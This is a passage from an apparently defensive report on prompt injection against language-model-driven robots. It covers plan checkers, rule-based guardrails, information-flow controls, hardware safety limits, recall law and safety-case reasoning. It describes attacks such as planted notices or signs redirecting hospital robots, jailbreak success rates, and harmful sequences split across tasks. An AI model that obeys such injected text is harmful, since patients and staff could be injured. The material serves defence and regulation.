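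Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy and the description of the room is accurate. A poisoned soft prompt in the planner does not affect a separate judge, but injected text may reach both models through a shared camera image or state description. When Samarakoon and colleagues had the same model check its own plan in a separate request, the attack success rate fell to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The checker received the photograph with the note still in it, so some notes may have misled the model during both planning and checking.

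The PROTEA tests also used a fixed set of harmful behaviours, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. A checker that looks only for harm also wouldn't flag a tray going to the wrong room. To catch that, it would need the user's original request.

### Rules that software can enforce

Conventional software can check a robot's plan against precise rules without being manipulated by anything in the plan, but it is hard to write rules that fit a changing building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that splits this work between a language model and conventional software.

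The robot's designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm anyone". While the robot works, a separate language model receives these rules and the robot's map of places and objects, but never the user's request. It converts each rule into an exact condition for the current surroundings. If someone is standing in region 4, for example, the condition might be "never go to region 4". The conditions use temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen, and the software combines them as

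φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

where each φᵢ comes from one rule and ∧ means "and". The software turns this formula into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it step by step. A plan that violates a condition never reaches the robot, which instead gets one that satisfies them all.

In simulation, jailbreaks from RoboPAIR made an unprotected robot adopt unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. When attackers had access to RoboGuard's internal state and adapted their attacks to it, the rate rose to 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut the rate from 100% to zero across 35 harmful requests. It blocked none of the safe tasks, but only ten were tested.

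Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies φ_safe. But a language model writes φ_safe, and the model can leave something out, such as the fact that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The tests used jailbreaks, which arrive through the user's request. RoboGuard keeps that request away from the model that writes the rules. Environmental injection could get around this barrier, because the rule-writing model will read any words the robot copies from a sign into its map. The researchers acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly corrupted one would cause failures.

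Later systems address other gaps. According to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), RoboGuard filters plans before the robot carries them out but does not supervise their execution. A plan can also leave the choice of route open. "Go to the pharmacy" might allow three routes, one of them through an isolation ward. *GARV* (2026) checks every route the plan permits and either certifies the plan or returns a route that breaks a rule.

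*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a safety monitor for when a person and a robot work side by side. The monitor is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the proofs apply directly to the code that runs. The proofs guarantee that the robot will not continue when the monitor's rules classify the situation as unsafe. The system has not yet run on a physical robot, and the guarantee does not protect a person whom the sensors fail to detect.

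### Keeping observations out of the plan

CaMeL, a defence designed for software agents, keeps untrusted text away from the language model that writes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Security policies use these labels to determine whether each action is allowed.

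For the errand to room 12, the program might have the robot drive to the ward, read the number on each door, and deliver the tray when the number is 12. A notice ordering robots to leave trays on the floor would reach only the quarantined model, which can't add a step to the program. That model could still return a false room number, and the tray would go to the wrong patient.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the guarantee fails if the quarantined model controls part of the sequence of steps. This is a serious limitation for robots, which often have to choose their next step based on what they see. A designer could write the permitted reactions in advance, such as "if the floor is wet, take the other corridor". A false sign could then trigger one of these reactions but couldn't add a new one.

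The labels also have to stay attached to information when robots exchange it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents, so that text one agent found in a database is still labelled untrusted when another receives it. Giving each robot its own request to the model is a weaker defence. Nagaraja and colleagues tried 12 variations of their attack against it, and one still got about 10% of the attacker's actions carried out.

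*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes the closest version for robots. An operator signs a digital mission that lists the permitted robot, objects, places, actions and times. Every piece of information is labeled with its source, such as "operator", "camera" or "audio", and a table specifies which sources may change which part of the mission. For example, text from the camera can't change the destination. Before each action, one program checks that the mission allows it and a separate program checks that it is physically safe. The robot moves only if both checks pass.

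In 240 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planners followed an injected change to the mission 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. The software only has to distinguish room 103 from room 101, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The tests used neither a robot nor a simulator, and Chepuri and Srivastava call them preliminary.

True information is harder to handle. In the hospital example, a notice redirects deliveries from a closed nursing station to another one. AuthGuard-R rejects the change even if the notice is genuine, so the medicine waits until somebody signs a new mission. A hospital would probably accept this delay for medicines but may want looser rules for clean towels.

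### Limits that no language model can change

When an unwanted command gets past these checks, the robot's conventional safety functions still apply. They need to run on a separate controller with its own sensors, and the planner must not be able to change their settings. In Nagaraja and colleagues' simulated kitchen, which had no such safety functions, the robots completed nearly every injected action they attempted.

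**Speed limits** reduce both the chance of a collision and its force. A robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², so tripling the 60 kg delivery robot's speed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second increases its energy ninefold, from 7.5 to 67.5 joules.

**Zone limits** keep the robot out of certain areas or at a distance from people. In simplified form, the distance it must keep is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d

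where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the robot takes to react, t_s the time it takes to stop, and d the distance it covers while braking. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes within 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres, S is 1.1 metres. A safety-rated laser scanner can measure the actual distance and trigger a stop without involving the planner.

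**Force limits** activate when an arm presses too hard. They help in jobs that require contact, where a minimum distance would make the work impossible.

Injected text can't override these limits, but the limits don't account for what the robot is doing or holding. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a deep cut if the gripper holds a knife. The Binghamton arm could have cut the toy hand slowly and gently enough to satisfy ordinary speed and force limits. The maker would also need a rule, such as one that stops the arm from approaching a person while it holds a sharp tool, and a reliable way to detect the tool. Steinberg and Gal note that the main standards for industrial and collaborative robots do not address attacks on how a language model interprets its input.

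### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these controls ultimately stop the robot, which is usually the right response for a machine that carries trays but could be the wrong one for a robot helping a patient out of bed. If the motors lose power, the arms may sag and drop the patient. If the brakes lock, the patient may be left hanging half-standing, unable to sit down or step away. Infusion pumps have a similar problem, because some patients depend on them for drugs that raise blood pressure and can deteriorate within minutes if the pump stops.

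Machine designers therefore distinguish between cutting the power at once, braking under control before cutting the power, and stopping with the motors still on to hold position. A safer response for the lifting robot would be to keep supporting the patient and lower them slowly onto the nearest seat. This routine should run on the separate safety controller so that the planner can't alter it. A carer should also be able to move the arms by hand if the routine fails.

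The fallback has to be possible at every moment, because a monitor that acts only after something has gone wrong may have no safe action left. Before each stage of the lift, the safety controller should confirm that it could still lower the patient from the next position. If the chair has rolled away, the lift should not begin.

A false warning could injure someone if it makes the robot stop in the wrong way. The lifting robot should not ignore shouts, since the patient may be the one shouting. But speech alone could trigger only a limited response, in which the robot pauses if it can hold the patient safely, lowers them if it can't, and calls a nurse in either case. An attacker could still cause a nuisance this way, but could not make the patient fall. The delivery robot can use a simpler rule, such as stopping for ten seconds and continuing if its scanner shows that the way is clear.

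### Harm built from permitted steps

Some attacks contain no step that is dangerous by itself. In a demonstration by Altaweel and colleagues, a robot that was supposed to serve coffee put a container of medicine in a box and then threw the box in the bin. Robots have legitimate reasons to do each of these things, and the harm comes from the order of the actions and what is in the box.

If a sign tricked a robot into throwing away a box that contained medicine, limits on speed, zone and force would permit every movement. A rule-based system such as RoboGuard could forbid the robot to discard medicine, but it would catch this plan only if the robot's map still recorded that the medicine was in the box. CaMeL could prevent the sign from adding this task, but not if the user's request was as broad as "tidy the room" and the robot decided what to throw away by reading labels.

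A plan checker has to work out a plan's consequences, and the models did worst at this. Of the six kinds of harm in the Binghamton tests, recall was lowest for the loss of important items, such as keys and medicines. PROTEA's running record of object locations helped most with these cases.

Limiting a robot to a narrow task can block a harmful plan even if no one recognises the danger. If the robot has permission to handle only a cup and a coffee machine, it can't pick up medicine. This protection weakens as the robot's job becomes more general, and many customers want general-purpose robots.

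An attacker could also split the steps of an attack across separate tasks. One robot might pour cleaning fluid into an unmarked jug in the morning, and another might fill a patient's glass from that jug in the afternoon. A checker with no memory of earlier plans would approve both. To catch the attack, it would need a lasting record of what the robots had moved and mixed, shared across the fleet and protected against false entries. Liu and colleagues reviewed 61 records of defences for embodied agents and found that most work concentrates on individual actions and their execution, with much less attention to long-term memory and trust between robots.

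## Recalls: correcting or withdrawing machines already in use

Engineers can build a speed cap or a locked drawer into a new robot, but many robots may already be in use without one. Their maker then has to modify them on site or remove them. Under US medical-device law, either step can be a recall.

### Corrections, removals and classes

FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a company's correction or removal of a marketed product that FDA considers in violation of the law and would otherwise take legal action against, such as seizure. In a correction, the company repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device without moving it. In a removal, the company moves the device elsewhere for the same kind of work. A software update that a hospital installs overnight or a new warning in the manual can therefore be a recall.

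FDA assigns each recall to a class according to the danger:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm to health.
- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is not likely to cause harm.

The maker nearly always starts the recall. If it refuses, and FDA finds a reasonable probability of death or serious harm, FDA can order the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. FDA can later amend the order to require a recall. Such orders are rare, and a letter from FDA may be enough to prompt a recall. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1143-2026*, a copy of FDA's data, records that Edan Diagnostics recalled a bedside monitor after FDA wrote to the company about possible security problems.

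eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals* requires a medical-device maker to report a correction or removal within ten working days of starting it, if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may present one. "Risk to health" covers the dangers that define Class I and Class II recalls. For a Class III recall, the maker only has to keep a record.

FDA applies the same logic to security updates. Under its 2016 guidance, a routine patch for a controlled risk is an enhancement, which makers generally don't have to report. Makers must report a patch for an uncontrolled risk unless they meet the 30-day and 60-day conditions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) lists no newer guidance for devices already on the market.

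A medical-device maker is the first to judge whether a risk is controlled, so it has some influence over whether an update becomes a public recall. Under similar rules, a robot maker could be tempted to rate the risk from a dangerous prompt injection as controlled. An outsider would need access to the test results to challenge that rating.

### Four medical recalls

The largest of these recalls involved pacemakers. In August 2017 Abbott, which had bought St. Jude Medical, released new firmware for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker ran in backup mode at 67 beats a minute.

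The update also carried risks, which Abbott estimated from its earlier firmware updates. About 0.161% of devices had gone back to the old firmware after an incomplete update, 0.023% had lost their settings, and 0.003% had stopped working altogether. If all 465,000 patients had accepted the update, these rates would have meant about 750 incomplete updates, 107 pacemakers without their settings and 14 that no longer worked.

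A patient deciding whether to accept the update could compare two probabilities. If an attack would do the same harm as a failed update, and the lesser problems are ignored, the update makes the patient safer only if

q > r

where r is the 0.003% chance that the update disables the pacemaker, and q is the chance that an attacker would otherwise disable it during the rest of its life. The break-even point is about 1 in 33,000. Nobody knew q.

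The FDA advised patients and doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit, and recommended against removing the implants early. Uptake therefore depended on hundreds of thousands of separate decisions. A failed update was most dangerous for patients who relied on the pacemaker for every heartbeat, so doctors could consider updating their devices only where temporary pacing was available.

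No update could fix Medtronic's affected MiniMed insulin pumps, so the company offered patients newer ones. The pumps are worn outside the body and can be replaced without surgery, so deciding to replace them was much easier than deciding to replace a pacemaker. By June 2019, Medtronic had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using the affected models. It did not know where all its pumps were, so it had to ask distributors about other patients.

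Illumina's April 2023 recall of its gene sequencers had legal consequences that the other recalls did not. One flaw had the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and could let an attacker take over a sequencer remotely and alter a patient's test results. Illumina told customers how to patch the software. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the US government. A whistleblower alleged that Illumina ignored security flaws in products it sold to federal agencies and misrepresented their security. The case was settled without a finding on whether this was true.

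Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* notes that the case relied on FDA's older quality-system rules, not on section 524B. The False Claims Act also covers suppliers of products other than medical devices. A robot maker could face a similar claim, even if no one had been hurt, if it assured a veterans' hospital that its robot resisted planted instructions while holding test results that showed otherwise.

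The most recent of these recalls began before a patch was available. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that an attacker could hijack an administrator's session in this medical imaging software, change or delete studies, and lock out legitimate users. FDA put the recall in Class II. Hospitals could keep using the software, but Intelerad, the maker, told them to restrict access while it developed patches.

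| Product | Date | Scale | Action | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Jude/Abbott pacemakers | August 2017 | About 465,000 in the US | Firmware update at a clinic | Risk from the update, and patients who went without it |
| Medtronic MiniMed pumps | June 2019 | About 4,000 identified US patients | Replacement with newer pumps | Pumps the company could not trace |
| Illumina sequencers | April 2023 | Several models | Software patch | Legal claims over earlier sales |
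| IntelePACS | November 2026 | Hospitals that use the software | Restricted access while patches are in development | The flaw itself |

A recall can also be very small. One affected 24 US CT scanners because of how GE had connected them to a particular server (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*). A robot maker might similarly need to correct only the robots in hospitals that gave the planner access to a certain database.

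### What the recall figures can show

*Medical Device Cybersecurity*, an FDA fact sheet marking ten years of its device centre's security team, reports 68 security-related recalls over the decade, or about seven a year. It doesn't give the decade's dates. Over the same period, the centre issued 17 safety alerts, and the centre and its partners identified 479 vulnerabilities. Most of these vulnerabilities can't have led to a recall of their own, although one recall may cover several.

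Outsiders would struggle to check the count of 68 because FDA's recall data for devices cleared through 510(k) have no category for security among their 42 causes, which include "software design" and "employee error". FDA recorded the flaw in GE's 24 scanners under "software design". A future register of robot recalls should have a field for planted instructions, or investigators will have to search the recall descriptions one by one.

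*Study* (Gaffney, 2012) describes an analysis of 1,845 medical device recalls by a team led by Daniel Kramer of Harvard Medical School. Software problems accounted for 15.1% of the recalls, but the team found only one recall that concerned security, in which measures meant to restrict access to a console failed. Security flaws may have been rare, or the reporting system may have been poor at finding them.

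One of the researchers tested the reporting system by telling FDA on 19 July 2011 about a software vulnerability in an automated external defibrillator. The report did not appear in FDA's public database until April 2012, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Software-related medical device recalls raise security, privacy concerns*. A delivery robot that makes 40 trips a day would make almost 11,000 trips in those nine months.

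The team also examined the instructions in recall notices. Of 523 recalls attributed to software between 2002 and 2010, 428 mentioned an upgrade but only 258 described how to install it. A hospital technician who has never updated a robot's planner would also need installation instructions.

In 2018, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published an audit of how FDA handled security problems in medical devices already on the market. Auditors found that FDA had not adequately tested its response to a security emergency, and that 2 of its 19 district offices had no written procedures for recalling vulnerable devices. FDA agreed with the recommendations and acted on many of them during the audit, but disputed the conclusion that its existing procedures were insufficient. The findings are too old to show how well FDA would perform today, but they suggest that agencies should rehearse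 robot recalls.

FDA had authorised 878 AI-enabled devices by March 2024, and they accounted for 162 recalls. Software design was the recorded cause of 68 (42%), compared with 32% of recalls of software-related devices in general. Makers were still investigating another 37 (23%), compared with 6% for software-related devices.

These figures are weak evidence about the danger from injection, because they cover every kind of fault and most of the devices analyse medical images or heart signals. But the high share of unexplained recalls may be a warning for robot makers, because a maker that can't establish why a model failed will struggle to show that an update fixed the problem.

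### Who can order a robot recall

In the United States, which agency oversees a robot recall depends on where the robot works. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers home robots. Makers must promptly tell the commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, and after a hearing it can order a repair, replacement or refund. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall of road vehicles with a safety defect. Makers carry out most recalls under both agencies without an order, as they do under FDA.

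The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can require employers to protect their staff from workplace robots and fine those that don't, but it can't order a robot's maker to recall the product. The robot that carries trays to room 12 is ordinarily not a medical device, a road vehicle or a consumer product, so if it had a dangerous flaw and its maker did nothing, no US federal agency would have a clear power to order a recall. The hospital could stop using its own robots, but other hospitals might never learn about the flaw.

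Authorities in the European Union have broader powers over workplace machines. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and in use, can require a maker to correct, withdraw or recall a machine that presents a serious risk. The Cyber Resilience Act will give them similar powers over products with serious cybersecurity risks when its main duties take effect in December 2027.

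EU law uses "recall" more narrowly than US law does, to mean getting a product back from its users. "Withdrawal" means stopping products in the supply chain from reaching users. An update that a robot downloads is a corrective measure in the EU but can be a recall in the US, so EU and US recall totals aren't comparable without adjusting for this difference.

| Robot | United States | European Union |
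|---|---|---|
| Home robot | Consumer Product Safety Commission | National authorities, under the General Product Safety Regulation and machinery rules |
| Robot that carries trays in a hospital | No clear federal power to order a recall | National authorities, under machinery rules |
| Robotaxi | NHTSA | National vehicle authorities and the European Commission |
| Surgical robot | FDA | National authorities, under medical-device rules |

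### Waymo's recalls in November 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Neither recall involved a known attack, but in both cases the vehicles had to work out what signs, cones or gestures required them to do.

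Waymo issued one recall after 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no permanent fix when it announced the recall, so it kept its cars off freeways across the country. California had already used its power over Waymo's operating permit to bar the cars from the state's freeways. A regulator can therefore stop a dangerous machine without a recall, and a hospital could write a similar power to suspend its robots into the purchase contract.

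The other recall concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, or the officer's position, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

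As with the genuine wet-floor sign, a self-driving car has to obey a real officer's gestures, but an impostor could use the same gestures to send it into danger. If an update makes cars respond more readily to hand signals, its tests should include signals from people with no authority to give them.

Waymo had tried to fix the freeway problem earlier in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 driving systems and describes six incidents in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo found that its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

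Waymo restricted freeway driving and began installing an update on 16 June. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. Waymo could move this quickly because it owned all the cars, so it had no outside owners to notify. But by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 because some of its cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected vehicles already had the updated software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

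Recall procedures can miss a fix that doesn't work. FDA's "effectiveness checks", for example, verify that customers received a recall notice and took the required action. They measure how far the fix has spread but not whether it works. Waymo's June update would have passed such a check because it reached every car. For a robot that acts on planted text, regulators should ask for the percentage of robots updated and the results of new attacks against the updated robots.

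Waymo's record also shows that a company can limit danger before it has a fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. All affected cars had these changes by 20 April, about two weeks before Waymo filed the recall. NHTSA accepted the report but required an amended one describing the eventual remedy.

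Restrictions can be narrower still, applying only in certain places at certain times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that during the school-bus dispute, local officials in Austin, Texas, wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem. A hospital could likewise keep a robot out of a busy corridor during visiting hours and let it run there at night.

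### Recalling a robot before anyone is hurt

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a robot recall for prompt injection. The lack of recorded injuries is not a good reason to delay a recall. When FDA evaluates the hazard from a device, it considers past injuries, but also how serious the harm could be, how likely it is, and which groups would be at greatest risk. Medtronic replaced insulin pumps, and Waymo took cars off freeways, without a known injury from the flaw.

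FDA's recall classes depend on the probability of harm, which is difficult to estimate because nobody knows how often attacks will occur. A practical solution is to separate the chance that somebody posts a malicious notice, which the maker can't measure, from the chance that the robot then does something dangerous, which the maker can test.

A recall would be justified if all of these conditions held:

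- Testers can repeatedly make the version in use perform a movement that could seriously injure someone.
- The attack needs only access that an ordinary visitor, patient or passer-by would have.
- The robot's separate limits on speed, force and position, switched on as they would be at work, don't prevent the movement.
- People who could be hurt are normally within reach.

The delivery robot from earlier sections meets these conditions if a posted notice makes it speed up near patients in 30 of 100 trials and it has no separate speed cap. Written plans alone, like those in the basket experiment, would not be enough.

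BT6's attack on the Unitree Go2 falls between these cases. It affected a physical robot, but without a success rate or a measurement of the force involved, it is weak grounds for taking every Go2 away from its owner. It is a good reason to remove the robot's built-in attack skill, and legitimate users would lose little.

The evidence needed to justify a fix depends partly on the harm the fix could cause. The pacemaker firmware update could have disabled a device that keeps someone alive, so even a small risk from the update mattered. Lowering a delivery robot's top speed mainly makes deliveries slower, so its maker can justify it on much weaker evidence. A robot that lifts patients is closer to the pacemaker, because a faulty update could make it drop someone.

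If robots had recall classes like FDA's, the delivery robot's flaw could begin in Class II, where FDA put the recalls of IntelePACS and Edan's monitors. It should move to Class I if the attack's wording becomes public or someone uses it in a hospital, because either would make serious harm more likely. The maker should protect patients without waiting for the move to Class I.

Regulators could avoid endless recalls by defining the defect, like a vulnerability identifier, by what text can make the robot do. A recall could then end once text can no longer make the robot do that. Some makers may otherwise object that recalls would never end, because every current planner can be misled by some text. A misleading sign that sends a tray down a longer corridor would not meet the conditions for a recall.

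### Update, disable, restrict or withdraw

An **update** suits a flaw with a clear, testable fix, such as adding a missing speed cap. It can also reach robots quickly if the maker manages them remotely. A retrained planner is less suitable for an urgent recall because it takes longer to test. The maker should also disable any robot that misses the update until the update is installed.

Disabling a skill is often faster than repairing it. If injected text can make the planner open the medicine drawer at the wrong time, the maker can remove the planner's access to the lock while the robot continues to deliver medicines. This works only if the dangerous act depends on an identifiable skill. A robot controlled by a single vision-language-action model may have no separate "swing the arm" function to turn off.

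**Restricting where a robot operates** gives the maker time to develop a fix, as it did for Waymo. The delivery robot could run only in staff corridors, where fewer strangers can post notices and fewer frail patients could be hit. A rule in the software or a physical barrier would enforce this more reliably than a letter to the hospital. Hospitals that own their robots may ignore a restriction that makes the robots much less useful, whereas Waymo could apply its freeway ban to its own fleet.

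**Withdrawing the machine** is the last option when the danger is serious and other measures can't contain it. Medtronic reached this point with its pumps. The maker of a robot that helps patients out of bed might have to withdraw it if planted speech could make the arms let go and the safety controller could not hold the patient. FDA's recall planning takes account of whether essential products will remain available, and a hospital's planning should too.

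The maker can use these options in sequence. On the day it confirms the flaw, it could move the delivery robot to staff corridors and lower its speed. A few days later, it could send an update that removes the planner's ability to raise the speed, and ask independent testers to attack the updated robot. If the testers can still make the robot speed up near people, the maker should withdraw it. Any replacement needs the same tests, because a newer robot may run on the same planner.

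## Safety cases for robots exposed to injected instructions

Before a recalled delivery robot returns to work, the hospital needs good reason to believe that planted text can no longer lead to a serious injury. A test report provides only part of this, because it gives the number of notices that failed to mislead the robot but no reasons to think those notices resemble the ones an attacker would write, and no account of what would happen if one worked. Other dangerous industries put this reasoning into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

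### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the use of safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Nuclear plants, railways, airlines and armed forces now use safety cases.

In its guidance for makers of infusion pumps, FDA names three main elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, such as "the robot never exceeds 0.3 metres per second near people". Evidence is information offered to support the claim, such as speed measurements. The argument is the explanation of why measurements taken in particular conditions are enough to support the claim.

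A claim also needs a stated context, because a robot that is safe in a level corridor may not be safe at the top of a staircase. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) adds that a claim may have limits on how long it applies and how uncertain it is. The document defines an assumption as a statement the writer has intentionally left unsupported. Writing assumptions down lets readers challenge them.

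In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The writer first has to define the pump (by its design document), routine use (by the user's guide) and "adequately safe" (every hazard reduced as low as reasonably practicable). The writer then splits the top claim into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and keeps dividing these until evidence can support each one directly.

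Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. Risk arguments explain how the design prevents harm, confidence arguments explain why the evidence is trustworthy, and operational arguments cover what staff do once the product is in use. When writers mix them, readers can lose track of how the product prevents harm.

### What FDA asked of infusion pumps

The FDA received about 56,000 reports of infusion pump problems from 2005 through 2009, and makers recalled pumps 87 times. The most common problems included software errors, broken parts, dead batteries, failed alarms and confusing controls. Makers had reported some causes as "unknown", but the FDA said later analysis traced many of these to design faults that the makers could have corrected.

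FDA therefore published draft guidance in April 2010 that asked makers to include a safety case when they applied to sell a new or modified pump. The final version followed in December 2014. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) explains that the systematic review a safety case requires makes people less likely to overlook information. FDA advises makers to develop the case alongside the pump, while the design is still cheap to change.

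Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reports FDA's view that makers' early assurance cases had not been particularly successful. The final guidance, which drew on FDA's experience of reviewing such cases, recommends that makers argue separately that their list of hazards is complete and justify the pass mark for each test. FDA reviewers also compare a maker's arguments with data on pumps already in use.

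The safety case became a normal part of an infusion-pump application, but its effect on patients is hard to measure because the same guidance covers factory inspections before clearance and surveillance after sale, either of which could also have made pumps safer.

In the guidance, FDA tells makers to consider intentional security breaches, but nearly all of its example causes are ordinary faults and mistakes. It lists an incorrect drug library as a software problem without mentioning that an intruder might have installed it, as was possible with Hospira's LifeCare pumps. FDA says the examples are only a starting point. A maker that used them as a checklist could write a safety case that looks complete but omits this attack. FDA's current cybersecurity guidance covers attacks in detail but has no section on safety cases.

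### Security cases, self-driving vehicles and AI models

IEC's technical report *Application of risk management for it-networks incorporating medical devices* (IEC TR 80001-2-9, 2017) applies the same method to security. It gives device makers and hospitals a reusable pattern for each of 19 "security capabilities", such as checking users' identity and keeping audit records. The pattern links threats to controls, and controls to evidence that they work.

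Some of its examples are security controls that cause new problems. Locking an account after several wrong passwords stops an attacker from guessing, but also lets the attacker lock out staff on purpose. Automatic logoff can endanger a patient if it interrupts work in an operating theatre. Letting anyone stop a robot by shouting presents a similar conflict.

A security case of this kind would not be enough for the delivery robot, because its claims are about whether security capabilities are in place. A robot could have secure logins and perfect audit records and still speed up because of a notice. IEC withdrew the report in September 2025. The newer ISO specification covers safety and security together and includes a pattern for AI. It also lets a hospital add its own information to the maker's case, which would suit a robot because the maker may not know where the hospital's stairs are.

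The main example for self-driving vehicles is UL 4600, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a standard for evaluating a safety case, with both self-assessment and independent assessment. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) requires a security plan but leaves the details of information security out of scope. It covers foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. A misleading road sign would probably count as foreseeable abuse, although it causes harm by changing the information the vehicle acts on.

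Researchers have also drafted safety cases for general-purpose AI models, arguing either that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular catastrophe or that safeguards would prevent it even if the model tried to cause it. A robot maker can similarly argue either that planted text rarely changes what the robot does or that the robot can't seriously hurt anyone even when its behavior does change.

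### The top claim for a delivery robot

Suppose the maker of the 60 kg delivery robot starts with this claim: injected instructions do not cause serious injury when the robot delivers meals and medicines on a hospital's general wards. The context has to settle at least these points:

- **Robot:** the versions of the hardware, planner and safety controller, and a top speed of 0.3 metres per second near people.
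- **Area:** level floors on general wards, with no access to intensive care or open staircases.
- **Load:** medicines in a locked drawer and meals in a closed compartment.
- **People:** staff, visitors and patients, including some who can't step aside quickly.
- **Attacker:** anyone who can enter a ward, post a notice or play a recording, but not someone who opens the robot's casing.
- **Serious injury:** death, a fracture, or a burn or poisoning that needs treatment.

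"Do not cause" is an absolute promise that no evidence could support. The maker could instead claim that a fleet of 1,000 robots will cause fewer than one expected serious injury through injection in ten years. If each robot faces one attempt a day, the fleet will face about 3.65 million attempts in that time. The claim is then

3,650,000 × s × q < 1

where s is the probability that an attempt succeeds and q is the probability that a success causes a serious injury. The rate of one attempt a day is an assumption, since nobody has measured it.

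The maker can support this claim by arguing that s is small (a rare-success argument) or that q is small (a limited-harm argument).

### The rare-success argument

If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to mislead the robot and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the attacks' success rate is about 0.1%. The same calculation gave 3% for 100 trials of a retrained planner. A single success in the 3,000 attempts would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

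If 1,000 robots each face one injection attempt a day, a bound of 0.1% on the success rate allows up to about one successful injection a day across the fleet. To show that the fleet would have no more than one a year, the maker would need about 1.1 million attempts without a success. At two minutes per attempt, this would take a single robot more than four years of continuous testing. Simulated tests would be much faster, but the maker would then need a confidence argument that the simulator reproduces the robot's camera and the lighting on the wards.

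The 3,000 attempts also have to be independent. If testers write 30 notices and show each one to the robot 100 times, and the planner nearly always responds to a given notice the same way, they have effectively tested only 30 cases. The upper bound on the share of such notices that work is then about 10%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 3,000 independent attempts.

Even with 3,000 different notices, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and real attackers adapt. Gemini 4 Argon resisted Kurakin and colleagues' weaker attacker on all 100 tasks. The same calculation would have put that attacker's success rate on such tasks at no more than about 3%, but the stronger attacker succeeded on 13%.

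If somebody publishes a notice that works 30% of the time, a fleet facing 1,000 attempts a day could go from one success a day to 300, even though the maker's test results would not change.

### The limited-harm argument

At 0.3 metres per second, the 60 kg robot carries ½ × 60 × 0.3² = 2.7 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 1 kg bag of sugar dropped from 28 centimetres. A separate controller has to enforce this speed limit. The limit slows the robot's work, since travelling a 60-metre corridor takes more than three minutes.

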